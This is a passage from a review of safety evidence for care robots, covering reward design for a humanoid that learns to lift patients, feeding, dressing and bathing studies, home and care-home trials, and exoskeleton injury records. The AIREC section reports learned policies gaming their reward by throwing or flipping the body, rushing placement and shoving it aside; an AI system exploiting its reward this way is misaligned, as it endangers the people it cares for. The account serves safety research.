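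Makers can also update less often. With an update every 90 days instead of every 30, the same 1,000 homes provide up to 540,000 transfers for each version, enough to support a claim of one serious harm in 180,000. Known faults that aren't urgent would then stay in the robots for up to three months. The maker would need a separate route for urgent repairs, and would have to decide after each one how much of the transfer count to keep.

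## Laboratory and simulation experiments on learned care tasks

Developers usually test a learned policy on simulated patients, manikins and people who can easily move away before letting it lift, feed or wash a patient. These experiments reveal faults that a paper analysis could miss, such as a lifting robot learning to throw the patient.

### How AIREC learned to lift

In the study by Miller and colleagues at Edinburgh and Waseda universities, the humanoid AIREC made that mistake in training. AIREC can move in 35 independent ways, and the simulated person has 15 joints. The robot must slide its arms between the body and the bed, lift the person, carry them across the room and lower them into a narrow wheelchair without tipping over. Random movements will almost never achieve this, so the policy needs a reward for partial progress.

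The researchers made three additions to what the policy observes and what earns it reward:

- They paired points on the robot with points on the body, for example the hands with the left shoulder and left thigh. The policy observes the distance between the points in each pair and earns reward for shortening it, which draws both arms around the body.
- They put a gate on the reward for transport. Moving the body towards the wheelchair pays only while the robot's hands and forearms stay close to it.
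- They drew a rough path from bed to chair, with 100 waypoints, and rewarded the policy for moving the body along it. The policy could depart from the path later if another route worked better.

The guidance part of the reward combines all three:

$$R = R_{\text{reach}} + \sigma R_{\text{path}}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d - d_0)/k}}$$

Here $d$ is the longest distance between the robot's hands or forearms and their paired points on the body, $d_0$ is 30 centimetres, and $k$ sets how sharply the gate closes. If $k$ is 5 centimetres, for example, a robot that keeps every distance within 10 centimetres collects 98% of the path reward. If one hand is 60 centimetres from its paired point, the robot collects almost none.

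Training took about an hour on one graphics processor, which ran 2,048 simulated transfers at once.

### A fault in the reward

The researchers also trained a baseline policy without the additions. Its reward for transport depended only on how far the body was from its goal. For the harder version of the task, in which the wheelchair stood further away behind an obstacle, they trained the baseline five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values. One of the resulting policies carried the body upside down by the ankles, two threw it overhead and backwards, and another flipped it through a full circle. Only one of the five completed the transfer.

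The learning algorithm worked correctly in all five runs, but the reward didn't depend on how the body travelled. The policy earned as much when the body flew towards the chair as when it carried the body to the same point, and flying was faster. With the new reward and the same training settings, the policy carried the body in much the same way in every run.

The baseline lacked all three additions, so this comparison can't isolate the gate's effect. The evidence for the gate comes from a simpler task, in which AIREC moved a large ball into a raised box and the researchers introduced the additions one at a time. With the paired points alone, the robot lifted the ball in both arms and threw it. After the researchers added the gate, it carried the ball to the box, and after they added the path, it also got the ball over the edge. The gate therefore stopped the robot from throwing the ball,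 and it probably stopped it from throwing a person too.

An assessor who saw only the baseline's one successful run might have approved a reward that failed in the other four. The five good runs with the new reward are encouraging, but at 95% confidence, up to 45% of training runs could still go wrong. A maker that retrains its policy would need to examine each new version, even if the reward stays the same.

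Miller and colleagues found other loopholes. At first they rewarded accurate placement at every moment, so the policy rushed to the chair to collect the reward for longer and placed the body less precisely. Suppose a rough placement scores 0.8 and a careful one 0.95, and the policy collects its score 30 times a second for the rest of a ten-second attempt. Arriving roughly after four seconds earns 144 points, while arriving carefully after seven earns about 86. (The scores are an illustration.) The researchers fixed this by paying only for improvement, which makes the total independent of speed:

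$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(u_t - u_{t-1}) = u_T - u_0$$

$u_t$ is the placement score at step $t$. They also withheld the reward for returning to a resting posture unless the body was in place, because the robot could otherwise earn that reward by pushing the body aside as it backed away.

Anyone who watched the simulation could see these faults. Excessive pressure on a rib would be much harder to see, and the published reward has no term for the force on the person's body. The gate measures distance, so it stays open even if the arm crushes the chest. Unlike a safety filter, a reward cannot block a dangerous movement after training.

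### From the simulator to the bedroom

In the physical test, AIREC replayed movements recorded in simulation, at a third of their original speed and without adjusting them to what it sensed. The mannequin was 155 cm tall but weighed only 15 kg, about as much as a four-year-old child. The researchers loosely wrapped its wrists and knees together to simplify the task. AIREC completed the transfer with the wheelchair in two different positions, but the same recording didn't always produce the same result, and some attempts failed. The researchers give no success rate.

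AIREC stops automatically if it comes close to tipping over, or if its joints exceed their limits for torque or position error. The joint limits often stopped it while it was lowering the mannequin into the chair, and the team couldn't overcome this.

The policy's most useful abilities therefore remain untested on the real machine. In simulation, it adjusted to bodies of different weights and sizes. In a separate test, it learned a tighter hold when the researchers trained it with random pushes of 300 to 500 newtons to the chest. A recording can't make either adjustment. Miller and colleagues accept that they have shown only that the movements are physically possible.

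Strength is another limit. They calculate that each shoulder needs about 375 newton-metres of torque to hold a 50 kg person half a metre away, but AIREC's shoulder motors are rated at 220. The 375 figure matches one arm carrying the person's whole weight plus its own 25 kg. If both arms share the person's weight equally, each shoulder needs about 245 newton-metres, which still exceeds the motors' rating. Stronger motors exist, but they would also let the robot press harder by mistake.

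The researchers regard safety as the more fundamental barrier. A typical neural policy has no formal guarantee that a small change in the situation won't lead to an unsafe action. They consider touch sensing over the robot's whole body essential for future versions.

### Earlier lifting robots and other ways to control them

Robots lifted people long before AIREC. Miller and colleagues credit a series of Japanese machines built between 2006 and 2015, including RI-MAN and RIBA, with the first robotic transfers of people from bed to chair. These robots followed predefined movements, and a caregiver did some of the work, such as lifting the legs and adjusting for the person's height. AIREC needs less human help, but it has so far carried only a mannequin. The caregiver beside RIBA was also a safeguard because they could notice pain or fear that the robot couldn't sense.

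Other researchers use model-based control, in which software calculates movements or contact forces from a physical model of the robot and the person. They have used it to help people stand up and to move a person's arm. It can provide safety guarantees, but these depend on an accurate model of the person, who may move unpredictably.

Imitation learning doesn't need such a model because it copies demonstrations. When Miller and colleagues tried to demonstrate the lift by remote control, the mannequin slipped faster than their expert could react. They also object that robots trained to reproduce a fixed demonstration can't respond well to unexpected movement. The objection is fair, but AIREC's physical test also used a fixed recording, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer than the alternatives on a real robot. The team suggests combining reinforcement learning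 with model-based control, which seems sensible for lifting because a single bad movement can break a hip.

### Feeding: when to offer the next bite

A feeding robot that moves its spoon accurately can still offer food at the wrong moment. In *WAFFLE*, Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when a person will want the next bite. The user wears a throat microphone and glasses with a motion sensor, which pick up chewing, speech and head movements. The robot moves forward when the predicted wait is at or below a threshold, and otherwise stops. Users set the threshold, so they can make the robot approach sooner or later.

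The researchers collected training data from 14 people without impairments, with an average age of 26, whom they strapped into a wheelchair to imitate severe motor impairment. Another 15 unimpaired people tested the trained robot. Most preferred it to a robot that waited for an open mouth and to one that fed them at fixed intervals. Two people with motor impairments also used it at home.

A preference for the robot's timing doesn't show that the timing is safe. Someone who swallows slowly after a stroke may stop chewing long before their mouth is empty, and a model trained on healthy diners could wrongly predict that they are ready for another bite. *FEAST* (2025), which describes another personalised feeding robot, reports that care recipients want a robot to adapt from meal to meal but stress safety, "especially when the system changes".

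*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports 16 failures in 444 runs (3.6%) during a long self-test by the robot's developers. The causes included a camera fault, tool collisions, a system freeze and false alarms from the monitor meant to catch problems.

*Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2025) used a simulated soft head with a moving jaw to study forces in the mouth. It compared ways of moving the spoon by their peak force, which can injure, and their total force over time, because even gentle pressure can become uncomfortable if it lasts. Such a model can identify the gentler movement, but it can't show what happens when a person coughs with the spoon in their mouth.

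### Dressing: an arm that moves

Robots have usually dressed people who kept their arms still. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, trained a policy in simulation and refined it with 192 real dressing trials, using camera images and force readings. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dressing in Motion*, trained a policy on 210 demonstrations with still arms. Their robot tracks the part of the arm that the sleeve hasn't covered and adjusts its movement to follow it.

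| | Hao and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in the final test | 12, aged 21 to 39 | 9 |
| Trials of the new method | 168 | 36 |
| Average share of the arm covered | 85% | 88% |
| Hardest movement | Lowering the arm (60% covered) | Taking an object (50% covered) |
| Safety limit on force | 18 newtons | 120 newtons |
| Other reasons for ending a trial early | No progress for more than ten steps, or the volunteer asked to stop | Invalid contact with the body, or a stall of more than five seconds |

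Sun and colleagues also report that the sleeve went on successfully in 89% of trials. But the 36 trials covered six kinds of arm movement, so the result for each kind is based on only about six attempts.

The two force limits are 18 and 120 newtons. Applied at a wrist half a metre from the shoulder, these forces can put 9 and 60 newton-metres of torque on the joint, respectively. In the earlier trials by Hao and colleagues, 95% of the recorded forces were at or below 8 newtons, which suggests that dressing rarely requires a strong pull. Their 18-newton limit therefore seems the better starting point, though nobody has shown that it is safe for a stiff shoulder.

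Hao and colleagues describe two failures in detail. In one, the sleeve caught beneath the elbow as the volunteer lowered their arm. In the other, the robot turned towards the upper arm too early and got stuck in front of the person. In both cases, the garment hid much of the arm from the camera. Some volunteers also pulled hard on the sleeve and the gripper when they lowered their arms. The training data may not have covered such pulling well. The robot took about a second for each step, which is a long delay if someone's arm suddenly jerks.

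### Bathing: how hard to press

A robot that reaches across someone to wash their arm may also touch their chest and stomach. Easing the pressure in one place can increase it in another, so the robot needs to prioritize some areas over others. In *PrioriTouch*, Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a robot that learns these priorities from the user. If the user says their stomach hurts a bit, the robot lowers its pressure limit for the abdomen and moves away. It then tests new priorities in a simulated copy of the scene before continuing on the person.

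The starting limits came partly from a survey of 98 people with an average age of 58, many of them with disabilities, about where they would accept a robot's touch:

$$F_{\max} = 0.7 \times F_{\text{pain}} \times S$$

Here $F_{\text{pain}}$ is a published pain limit for the body part, and $S$ compares how often people accepted touch there with how often they accepted it at the place where they accepted it most. This gives more protection to places where touch is unwelcome, but acceptance is a poor guide to how much force a body part can withstand. People readily accept help with their arms, for example, but the skin there may be among the first to tear.

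Eight people without visible mobility limitations tried the robot. Seven preferred it to a simpler version that changed its priorities whenever a force went over its limit. One participant said that both versions got stuck at first. Like the pain tests, the method depends on users who can feel discomfort and report it.

In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, researchers recorded clinicians washing six able-bodied adults aged 22 to 31. A robot then reproduced the movements, but only on a mannequin and at a twentieth of the clinicians' speed. When it replayed a movement without feedback, it pressed much harder than the clinician had and made the mannequin shake. Feedback from pressure sensors largely solved this but created a new problem when friction curled the robot's fingers. The fingers could no longer reach the target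 pressure, so the arm kept pushing inwards. The researchers limited how long the arm could keep trying, and they consider the system not yet ready for people.

Counting completed tasks can hide unsafe contact. In *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, He, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested bathing movements on a simulated body with soft tissue. One controller, which chose among preset movements, completed 102 of 140 tasks (72.9%). The researchers then checked whether it had touched the right body part and kept its force within 35 newtons on the arm or 21 on the abdomen. Only 79 attempts (56.4%) passed, so more than a fifth of the completed tasks had involved the wrong place or too much force.

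### What mannequins, simulated bodies and volunteers can show

Mannequins and simulated bodies are well suited to testing weight, reach and balance because a robot can drop them repeatedly without hurting anyone. A robot that can't reliably lift a mannequin shouldn't lift a patient. Success with a mannequin is weaker evidence than failure, since a patient is usually heavier and may move. Even a realistic simulation depends on what its makers measured. He et al. matched their simulated soft body to a care mannequin's response to pushes, so it may be accurate for that mannequin but wrong for an old person's arm.

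Healthy volunteers have real skin and can report discomfort, but they may do better with a design that is wrong for patients. *A Pivot-Based Kirigami Utensil for Hand-Held and Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2026) tested a utensil meant to help people with motor limitations eat without spilling. As the researchers had expected, students without disabilities did better by hand with a commercial utensil that works much like an ordinary spoon. The older volunteers in *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026), from a project on robotic touch in geriatric care, were also all healthy.

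Volunteers can't reproduce a spasm. Hao and colleagues used large arm movements to imitate tremors and spasticity, but their volunteers mostly copied a video and could relax if the sleeve caught. A person having a spasm may be unable to stop pulling against the robot.

Most of the healthy young adults who helped Hao and colleagues collect training data had tired arms by the end of sessions lasting an hour or more, so the researchers limited the number of trials in the final test. A frail user's arm may sink within the first minute, and lowering the arm was the movement the robot handled worst.

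Fear is harder to study because volunteers know they can stop the experiment. A patient who wakes up confused in a robot's arms may stiffen, grab the machine or try to climb out. Ratings from calm volunteers don't show how a robot would handle these reactions.

When a person resists, the robot may have to give way. In AIREC's training, pushes to the chest were disturbances to overcome, and the policy learned to hold the body more tightly. A tighter hold could prevent a fall during a spasm, but it is the wrong response to someone who is pushing because they want to be put down.

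## Trials with patients, in care homes and in private homes

Trials of assistive robots with patients and care home residents have lasted from a single meal to half a year. The longest home trials mostly involve robots that give reminders and don't touch anyone. Robots that feed people have spent far less time with users, usually with researchers in the room. By contrast, people have used powered exoskeletons at home for months, but with a trained companion beside the wearer.

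### Trials with a comparison group

Frail people fall, bruise and choke when no robot is present, so a count of injuries means little unless researchers know how many would have happened anyway. Suppose 50 care home residents each fall 1.5 times a year on average. Over three months they would have about 19 falls, and chance alone could easily make that 15 or 23. If a robot caused three more, nobody could tell from the total. (The figures are an illustration.)

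A randomised trial deals with this by assigning the robot at random. In a trial published in 2024, the US Department of Veterans Affairs enrolled 161 veterans with spinal cord injuries, whose median age was 47. All kept their wheelchairs, and about half also took a powered exoskeleton home for four months. The exoskeleton group did no better on the main measures of mental and physical health. They walked only about a mile and a half a month in the device, largely because a companion had to be present and often wasn't available.

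At 0.3 metres a second, a typical exoskeleton pace, walking a mile and a half a month takes a little over two hours. Each person therefore walked for roughly nine hours during the four months at home, which is much less evidence about harm than you might expect from a four-month trial.

*Social robots in advanced dementia* reports on therapy sessions that involved no lifting or feeding. Nursing home patients had sessions two days a week for three months with NAO, a small humanoid, or PARO, a robot pet, while a control group had neither. The first phase included 101 patients, and the second, with 110, replaced NAO with a real dog. In the first phase, apathy improved in both robot groups. Cognition declined in the NAO group on a standard test, but not on a version designed for severe dementia. The researchers assigned patients by living unit, so differences between the units could explain either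 result.

Researchers can also compare the same people with and without a robot. *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline* describes a 32-week study of a companion robot called Kabochan in care facilities for people with dementia. Residents alternated between eight weeks without the robot and eight weeks with it, completing the cycle twice. If falls rose each time a robot arrived and dropped each time it left, illness alone would be unlikely to explain the pattern. This design works less well for a robot that physically supports people, because someone who has stopped practising how to stand up doesn't regain the ability on the day the robot leaves.

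### Months at home with a robot that gives reminders

The University of New Hampshire has run one of the longest home trials. *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) describes pilots with five families, each lasting about six months. One pilot had finished by November 2025. The robot works without an operator. It uses cameras and sensors around the home to recognise what the person is doing, then offers a reminder, an exercise routine or an alert.

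The researchers adapt the software to each household. One robot suggests a walk when the temperature passes 65°F (18°C). Another family needed an alert because the husband, who was recovering from a hip fracture, sometimes tried to get out of bed at night. Because the five households use different software, each provides only a small safety record of its own, and six months without an incident in the first home is little evidence of whether the bed alert works in the second.

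*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a couple who live with a robot from the same laboratory. Brian Marquis, 59, has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash. His wife Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. Their robot is a Stretch 4, a wheeled machine made by Hello Robot. It leads Brian through exercises, reminds him about meals, water and medicine, and prompts him to wash once he has entered the bathroom. The usual version of Stretch 4 has a gripper that can hold out a water bottle for someone to drink through a straw, but the care plan on the couple's wall consists of instructions and reminders.

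A robot can contribute to an injury without touching anyone. Brian stands up to exercise when the robot prompts him, and he could fall. Brenda used to have groceries delivered because she was afraid to leave him alone for long. Now she goes out while the robot keeps him on schedule, which benefits her a good deal, but nobody is there to help him up if he falls. A trial of such a robot should therefore count falls during the carer's absences separately, and compare the time the patient spends alone before and after the robot arrives.

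Six months is long enough to reveal faults that a demonstration would miss. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues advise teams to log missed dockings, network failures, clock drift and the time a robot takes to recover. For example, a robot whose clock has drifted by an hour may prompt someone to take medicine at the wrong time every day. The New Hampshire robot also depends on experts to maintain it. Momotaz Begum, who leads its technical development, calls it "still a research prototype maintained by graduate students".

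Other home trials have been shorter. About a decade ago, the European Hobbit project put a wheeled robot with an arm into the homes of 16 people aged 75 or older for around three weeks each. It could give reminders, pick things up from the floor and call for help. In *Co-STAR* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026), nine people with dementia had a robot at home for a week of daily mental exercises. They completed nearly half of the sessions, often after a relative helped them start.

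*Immersive participatory design of assistive robots to support older adults* tested an earlier approach to making Stretch useful for physical tasks. An occupational therapist and an engineer from Hello Robot worked in a couple's home for two periods of two weeks, and the team improved the robot in between. The man receiving care sketched tools for its arm. This is a good way to design a robot, but it can't show how the robot would behave once the engineer has left.

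Repeated home use is still uncommon for robots that handle objects. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes one such deployment, in which paralysed users controlled a mobile robot arm through sensors that read faint muscle signals. It notes that researchers have tested many similar systems in laboratories, where failures have minor consequences.

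### Feeding robots outside the laboratory

Feeding trials offer some of the most detailed records of deliberate contact between robots and people at home. Nanavati and colleagues tested their feeding arm in an office, a conference room and a cafeteria with six users aged 42 to 62 who had paralysis or stiff joints. One researcher ate with the participant, another took notes and a third monitored the software, ready to shut it down. The participants ate 137 bites in all, and researchers intervened 24 times, for example to move the plate, straighten the fork or restart the code.

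The researchers measured errors, success rates, workload and users' opinions. They counted a bite transfer as successful if the robot stopped where the person could eat the food. A transfer would therefore count as a success even if the person then choked, while a harmless stop too far from the mouth would count as a failure, so the success rates don't show how many adverse events occurred. Four of the five outside participants, as well as the disabled team member, agreed that they had felt confident they would stay safe.

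When the team member, Jonathan Ko, ate ten meals with the arm at home, windows, lamps and reflective surfaces often interfered with the software that finds the face. Reflections on his forehead once caused false detections, so he had a caregiver put a cap on him. In some lighting he steered the robot to his mouth himself because he didn't want to risk it coming near his eyes on its own. The robot delivered at least 80% of the bites on its own in six of the ten meals. In an article from the University of Washington (2025), Ko also mentions that a robot that is too heavy might tilt the table.

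Ko's record reflects the abilities of an unusually capable user as well as the robot's performance. He had helped develop the arm, recognised when its perception was unreliable and knew how to take over. Lamps and windows could cause the same perception problems in the home of someone with dementia, who might not notice them.

*FEAST* reports tests of a feeding robot in two homes in January 2025. One user had multiple sclerosis and leaned forward to take food from a metal fork. The other had a spinal cord injury and little neck movement, so the robot put a soft silicone fork inside their mouth. Both users were co-authors of the study. After a practice meal, each ate three meals over the next four days. The user and a researcher each had an emergency stop button.

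Researchers intervened 18 times during the six meals, including seven times in the first. Most causes were mundane, such as a damaged marker on the mug or a recurring network fault. It matters more for safety that the researchers also entered the height of the table and the position of the user's head for each new scene, because the software uses these values to reject dangerous movements. In ordinary use a carer would have to enter them, possibly in a hurry, and a wrong value could weaken the protection for the whole meal.

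Users could change the robot's behaviour by asking in ordinary language. A language model turned each request into new settings, and the software rejected any settings outside preset ranges. One user asked to end each sip by pressing a button, and the model also applied the change to the fork and the face wiper. The user noticed the error and eventually corrected it. The error stayed within the safety limits, but it changed how the user had to make a tool move away from their face.

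The other user had a similar problem, although no error had occurred. While the wiper was at their mouth, they couldn't see the screen explaining what the robot was waiting for. They suggested adding a small display to the gripper, which would help people who can read it and remember what it means.

Patients who haven't helped design a robot may find it much harder to use. *RAF-HI* tested a feeding robot, which used foundation models to recognise food, over eight meals with two inpatients on a hospital's spinal cord injury floor. The robot picked up food in 88% of attempts and delivered it in 87%, but there were 36 interventions, and the patients rated its usability at 47.5 out of 100, an F. Their average workload score was 43, above the benchmark of 37. Both *FEAST* users had average scores well below that benchmark.

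The three teams recorded between 3 and 4.5 interventions per meal. They may have defined an intervention differently, so the figures can't be used to rank the robots. At that rate, someone who ate three meals a day with such a robot would need expert help about 9 to 14 times a day. Those interventions may be the reason a trial had no injuries, since a researcher who straightens a loose fork may prevent an accident without anyone knowing.

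Some feeding trials have been larger or longer. IoT World Today's *Robot Helps Feed Patients with Mobility Issues* reports that a Cornell University robot fed 13 people with various conditions in a laboratory, a medical centre and a home. The robot can tell a spasm from an intentional bite. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) mentions a Cornell study in which a feeding robot spent a month in one home. At three meals a day, that would be about 90 meals, enough to expose common faults but too few to reveal rare harms.

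### Pilots in care homes

Care homes are a sensible place to start trials because staff can step in. Many of the robots there still do little that involves physical contact. Lio, a padded wheeled robot with an arm from the Swiss company F&P Robotics, has worked in care facilities in Switzerland and Germany, where it carries items and entertains residents. Soft covers and limits on speed and force reduce the harm if it bumps into someone. Euronews' *Cuando el cuidador es un robot* (2026) describes social robots in Germany that chat with older people and remind them to take medicine.

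In July 2026, the Japanese nursing home operator Charm Care began trying out cinnamon, a two-legged humanoid robot about 170 cm tall. According to APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), a company press release, the robot can already patrol, and its developers plan to have it help answer nurse calls. The companies say that residents have responded positively, but neither company is neutral, because Charm Care is investing ¥300 million in the robot's maker. Even on patrol, a humanoid of this size could fall onto a frail person, a hazard that a wheeled robot with a low centre of gravity mostly avoids.

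Some institutional trials proceed in stages. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) describes a robot that leads memory exercises. The team tested it with healthy older adults at a senior centre before testing it with people with dementia, in sessions of 5 to 30 minutes run by researchers and care staff. Testing first with people who can describe problems makes sense, and would be even more useful for a robot that touches people.

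Other pilots mainly study how people react. In *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*, a person drove a Stretch robot with a game controller to imitate voice control. This kept the robot's actions consistent but meant that participants never encountered an autonomous robot's mistakes. In *How can robots facilitate physical, cognitive, and social engagement*, a Stretch robot at a skilled nursing facility held out a ball for a resident to touch with a hand or foot. The resident soon seemed to lose interest.

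*Kiri-Spoon* (2025) involved more contact. Five men with limited arm movement, average age 40, who lived in a care institution, tried a new spoon over two visits. Some used it attached to Obi, a commercial feeding robot that repeats fixed scooping movements. The institution's leading occupational therapist supervised the sessions for safety.

### Time and contact compared

The table lists the main trials, with the longest first.

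| Trial | Participants | Time with the robot | Task | Who was on hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire homes (Sanborn) | Five families affected by dementia | About six months each | Reminders and alerts | Family |
| Veterans' exoskeletons | 161 people with spinal cord injuries, about half using the device | Four months | Walking, strapped to the robot | A trained companion |
| *Social robots in advanced dementia* | 101 nursing home patients, then 110 | Three months per phase, two days a week | Therapy sessions with a humanoid or robot pet | Therapy setting |
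| *Immersive participatory design of assistive robots to support older adults* | One couple | Two periods of two weeks | Household and care tasks the couple chose | A therapist and an engineer |
| Hobbit | 16 people aged 75 or older | About three weeks each | Reminders and picking things up | Usually nobody from the project |
| Akinrintoyo and Salomons | Nine people with dementia | One week | Mental exercises | Family |
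| Nanavati and colleagues, at home | One man with paralysis | Ten meals in five days | Bringing a fork to the mouth | Two or three researchers |
| *RAF-HI* | Two hospital inpatients | Eight meals | Feeding | A team that intervened 36 times |
| *FEAST* | Two people with paralysis or multiple sclerosis | Six meals, plus practice | Feeding, drinking and face wiping | Researchers with a stop button |
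| Nanavati and colleagues, on campus | Six people with motor impairments | One meal each | Bringing a fork to the mouth | Three researchers |
| *Kiri-Spoon* | Five care home residents | Up to two visits each | Eating with a new spoon | An occupational therapist |

Some contact trials, such as those with exoskeletons, were long. But in every contact trial in the table, someone stood ready to help, while the New Hampshire and Hobbit robots could be alone with a user. An exoskeleton is also easier to test thoroughly before anyone takes it home than a feeding or lifting robot, because it makes much the same movement at every step.

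Where patients were present, the robots that touched them learned on site only within narrow limits, such as adjusting how the fork picks up food or how long the robot waits. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) allowed much more learning. People who care for older adults visited a research home three times, taught new tasks to a pair of robot arms and eventually invented tasks of their own. Only the carers took part, so the study can show whether they can teach a robot but not whether what the robot learns is safe for patients.

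### Who took part

People with severe dementia took part in trials of robots that talk or act as pets, but participants in feeding trials could generally give the robot instructions and stop it with a button or tablet. Feeding trials need such users at this stage, because it would be reckless to start with someone who can't object. As a result, there is hardly any evidence about people who need physical help and can't supervise the robot giving it.

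Age is another gap, since none of the six people in the trials by Nanavati and colleagues was over 62. A 45-year-old with a spinal cord injury may need full help with eating but still have strong skin and swallow reliably, whereas an 85-year-old recovering from a stroke may be able to lift a spoon yet choke on food that the robot delivers correctly.

Formal exclusion criteria keep some of the people at greatest risk out of trials. The exoskeleton trial screened out veterans with very low bone density because the device can break a weak leg. A maker that sells the device to people with severe osteoporosis therefore can't cite the trial as evidence that it is safe for them.

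Some people also exclude themselves from trials. In a survey of 104 people aged 65 or older in South Korea, reported by The Korea Daily, 31.7% were worried about robots touching their bodies. People with this worry are probably less likely to volunteer, so trials, like laboratory tests, may miss much of the fear that a care home will encounter when it buys a robot for all its residents.

A patient's condition can also change during a trial. One person with disabilities interviewed for *FEAST* expected to need new settings as their disease progressed. Another had a breathing tube in their neck and had to eat slowly, while one of the home users asked the robot to feed them as fast as it could. A five-day trial can't show whether anyone would notice if a user's usual feeding speed became too fast for them.

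### Benefits, and the cost of going without help

Trials of these robots have reported benefits for users. An occupational therapist rated Ko "dependent" at meals before he used the feeding arm at home. With the robot, he needed only supervision, meaning a carer on standby. Participants in the campus trial generally felt more in control and more independent with the robot than when a caregiver fed them. Both *FEAST* users said the same when comparing the robot with their professional caregivers. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes the results of earlier real-world trials as positive for safety and comfort, although cost, complexity and limited adaptability remain problems.

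Independence matters for health as well as dignity. A friend of Ko's who helped design the feeding arm, but died before he could try it at home, said he had long let only his mother feed him. He was so uncomfortable with other people doing it that he sometimes didn't eat. For someone like him, a robot's risks should be compared with the risks of missing meals, and a robot that occasionally drops food could still leave that person healthier.

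The evidence on how the robots affect carers is more limited. Ko's caregiver did laundry while he ate, and Brenda Marquis says her robot saves her hours of work a day. But Ko expected his caregivers to offer to feed him themselves if the robot took too long to set up, and he thought that would be reasonable. The relatives in Akinrintoyo and Salomons's trial had to help start many sessions. The New Hampshire team plans a randomised trial with standard routines for every home, which could measure whether carers' strain falls overall.

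The high cost of human care strengthens the supporters' case. Carers told the New Hampshire researchers that help at home costs nearly $6,000 a month and long-term care more than $100,000 a year. A Stretch 4 sells for nearly $30,000, about the price of five months of help at home. However, a robot that gives reminders replaces only part of a carer's work, and the buyer also needs someone to maintain it.

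Many families can't find a carer at any price. Brenda Marquis turned to robotics because she and her husband couldn't recruit enough help. Someone in that position may reasonably accept a risk that a well-staffed care home shouldn't accept, provided the robot does the work they lack help with.

No such comparison is possible yet for moving and transferring people, because none of the trials in the table had a robot that had learned to lift do so with a patient. The 115 nursing home workers in The Korea Daily's report rated this work as their greatest burden, at 72.3 points out of 100, and it was also where they most wanted robots.

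## Recorded incidents and what the records leave out

Robots that learn to lift people have rarely been used outside the laboratory, so most recorded injuries involve older machines, such as powered exoskeletons, treadmill robots that move a patient's legs, motorised lifts and power-assisted walkers. Most of these machines follow fixed programs, but they apply motor force to frail people every day, often without researchers present. Their accidents are therefore the closest available guide to what learning robots might do.

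In the United States, the main record is MAUDE, the FDA's public database of reported problems with medical devices. The FDA counts 17 reports about powered exoskeletons received from 2021 to 2025, six of which involved a broken bone. Seven of the 17 carry a code meaning that nobody identified a problem with the device or its use, and four carry a code for insufficient information. The database may therefore not explain more than half of the reports.

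### Bones that broke without a fall

Most people who walk in an exoskeleton have paralysed legs, and bones that no longer carry weight grow thin. *Risk and adverse events related to lower limb exoskeletons* (2018) compared public reports of harm with the risks the FDA had identified, and concluded that bone fracture was a serious risk that earlier research had not considered.

Records on the ReWalk exoskeleton show how little an incident report can reveal. In August 2017, its maker recalled the Personal 6.0 model after complaints of an injury to the two bones of the lower leg, according to the recall database of ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists. RegDataLab's *Z-0944-2018 Class II Terminated* reports that the recall covered 127 devices and ended in November 2019. Failure First, a research project on failures of AI-driven machines, summarises a September 2024 MAUDE report on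 the same model. A user's shin bone broke while the exoskeleton was raising them from a chair, with no fall or collision. Failure First points out that such a report can't show how dense the bone was, how hard the motors pushed, how fast the leg moved or whether a spasm added to the load. The remedy depends on these details, because a clinic can screen out people with thin bones, but only the maker can change how fast the device stands someone up.

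Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues (2020), in *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events During the Use of Stationary Gait Robots*, retell doctors' more detailed account of a similar fracture. The patient, whose legs were partly paralysed, trained on the Lokomat, a pair of robotic legs fixed above a treadmill, with a harness carrying half their weight. They completed 18 half-hour sessions, and nobody noticed anything unusual during training. At the start of the nineteenth, they complained of pain at the front of the knee, and the doctors found a fracture at the top of the shin bone. A bone scan after the injury showed low density, but not the severe osteoporosis that would have ruled out the Lokomat, so screening the patient beforehand under the existing rule would probably not have prevented the training.

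*Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, a report on a US trial, describes two fractures linked to the device. Both happened during a participant's first attempts to stand and step, and neither followed a fall. Radiology reports suggested that both people might already have had an undiagnosed break in the heel bone. The team then added X-rays of both feet to its screening and saw no further device-related fractures. The X-rays may well have helped, but two fractures are too few to show that more would have followed without them.

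### A stop that swung a wheelchair, and lifts that toppled

Japanese investigators often publish a technical cause of an accident. The Japanese health ministry's *福祉用具に係る重大製品事故について* lists serious accidents with care equipment since 2021. Few of the machines are strictly robots, but several use motors to move people.

In September 2021, a wheelchair fitted with a Yamaha power unit swung towards a wall on a ramp, and the rider injured their right shoulder when they put out a hand. Badly tightened screws had fallen out of the right wheel's clutch, so the motor no longer drove that wheel. The unit detected the fault and stopped both motors, as designed. The left wheel stopped but the disconnected right wheel kept rolling, which turned the chair left. A two-armed robot that halts both arms after one has lost its grip could likewise tip the person it is holding.

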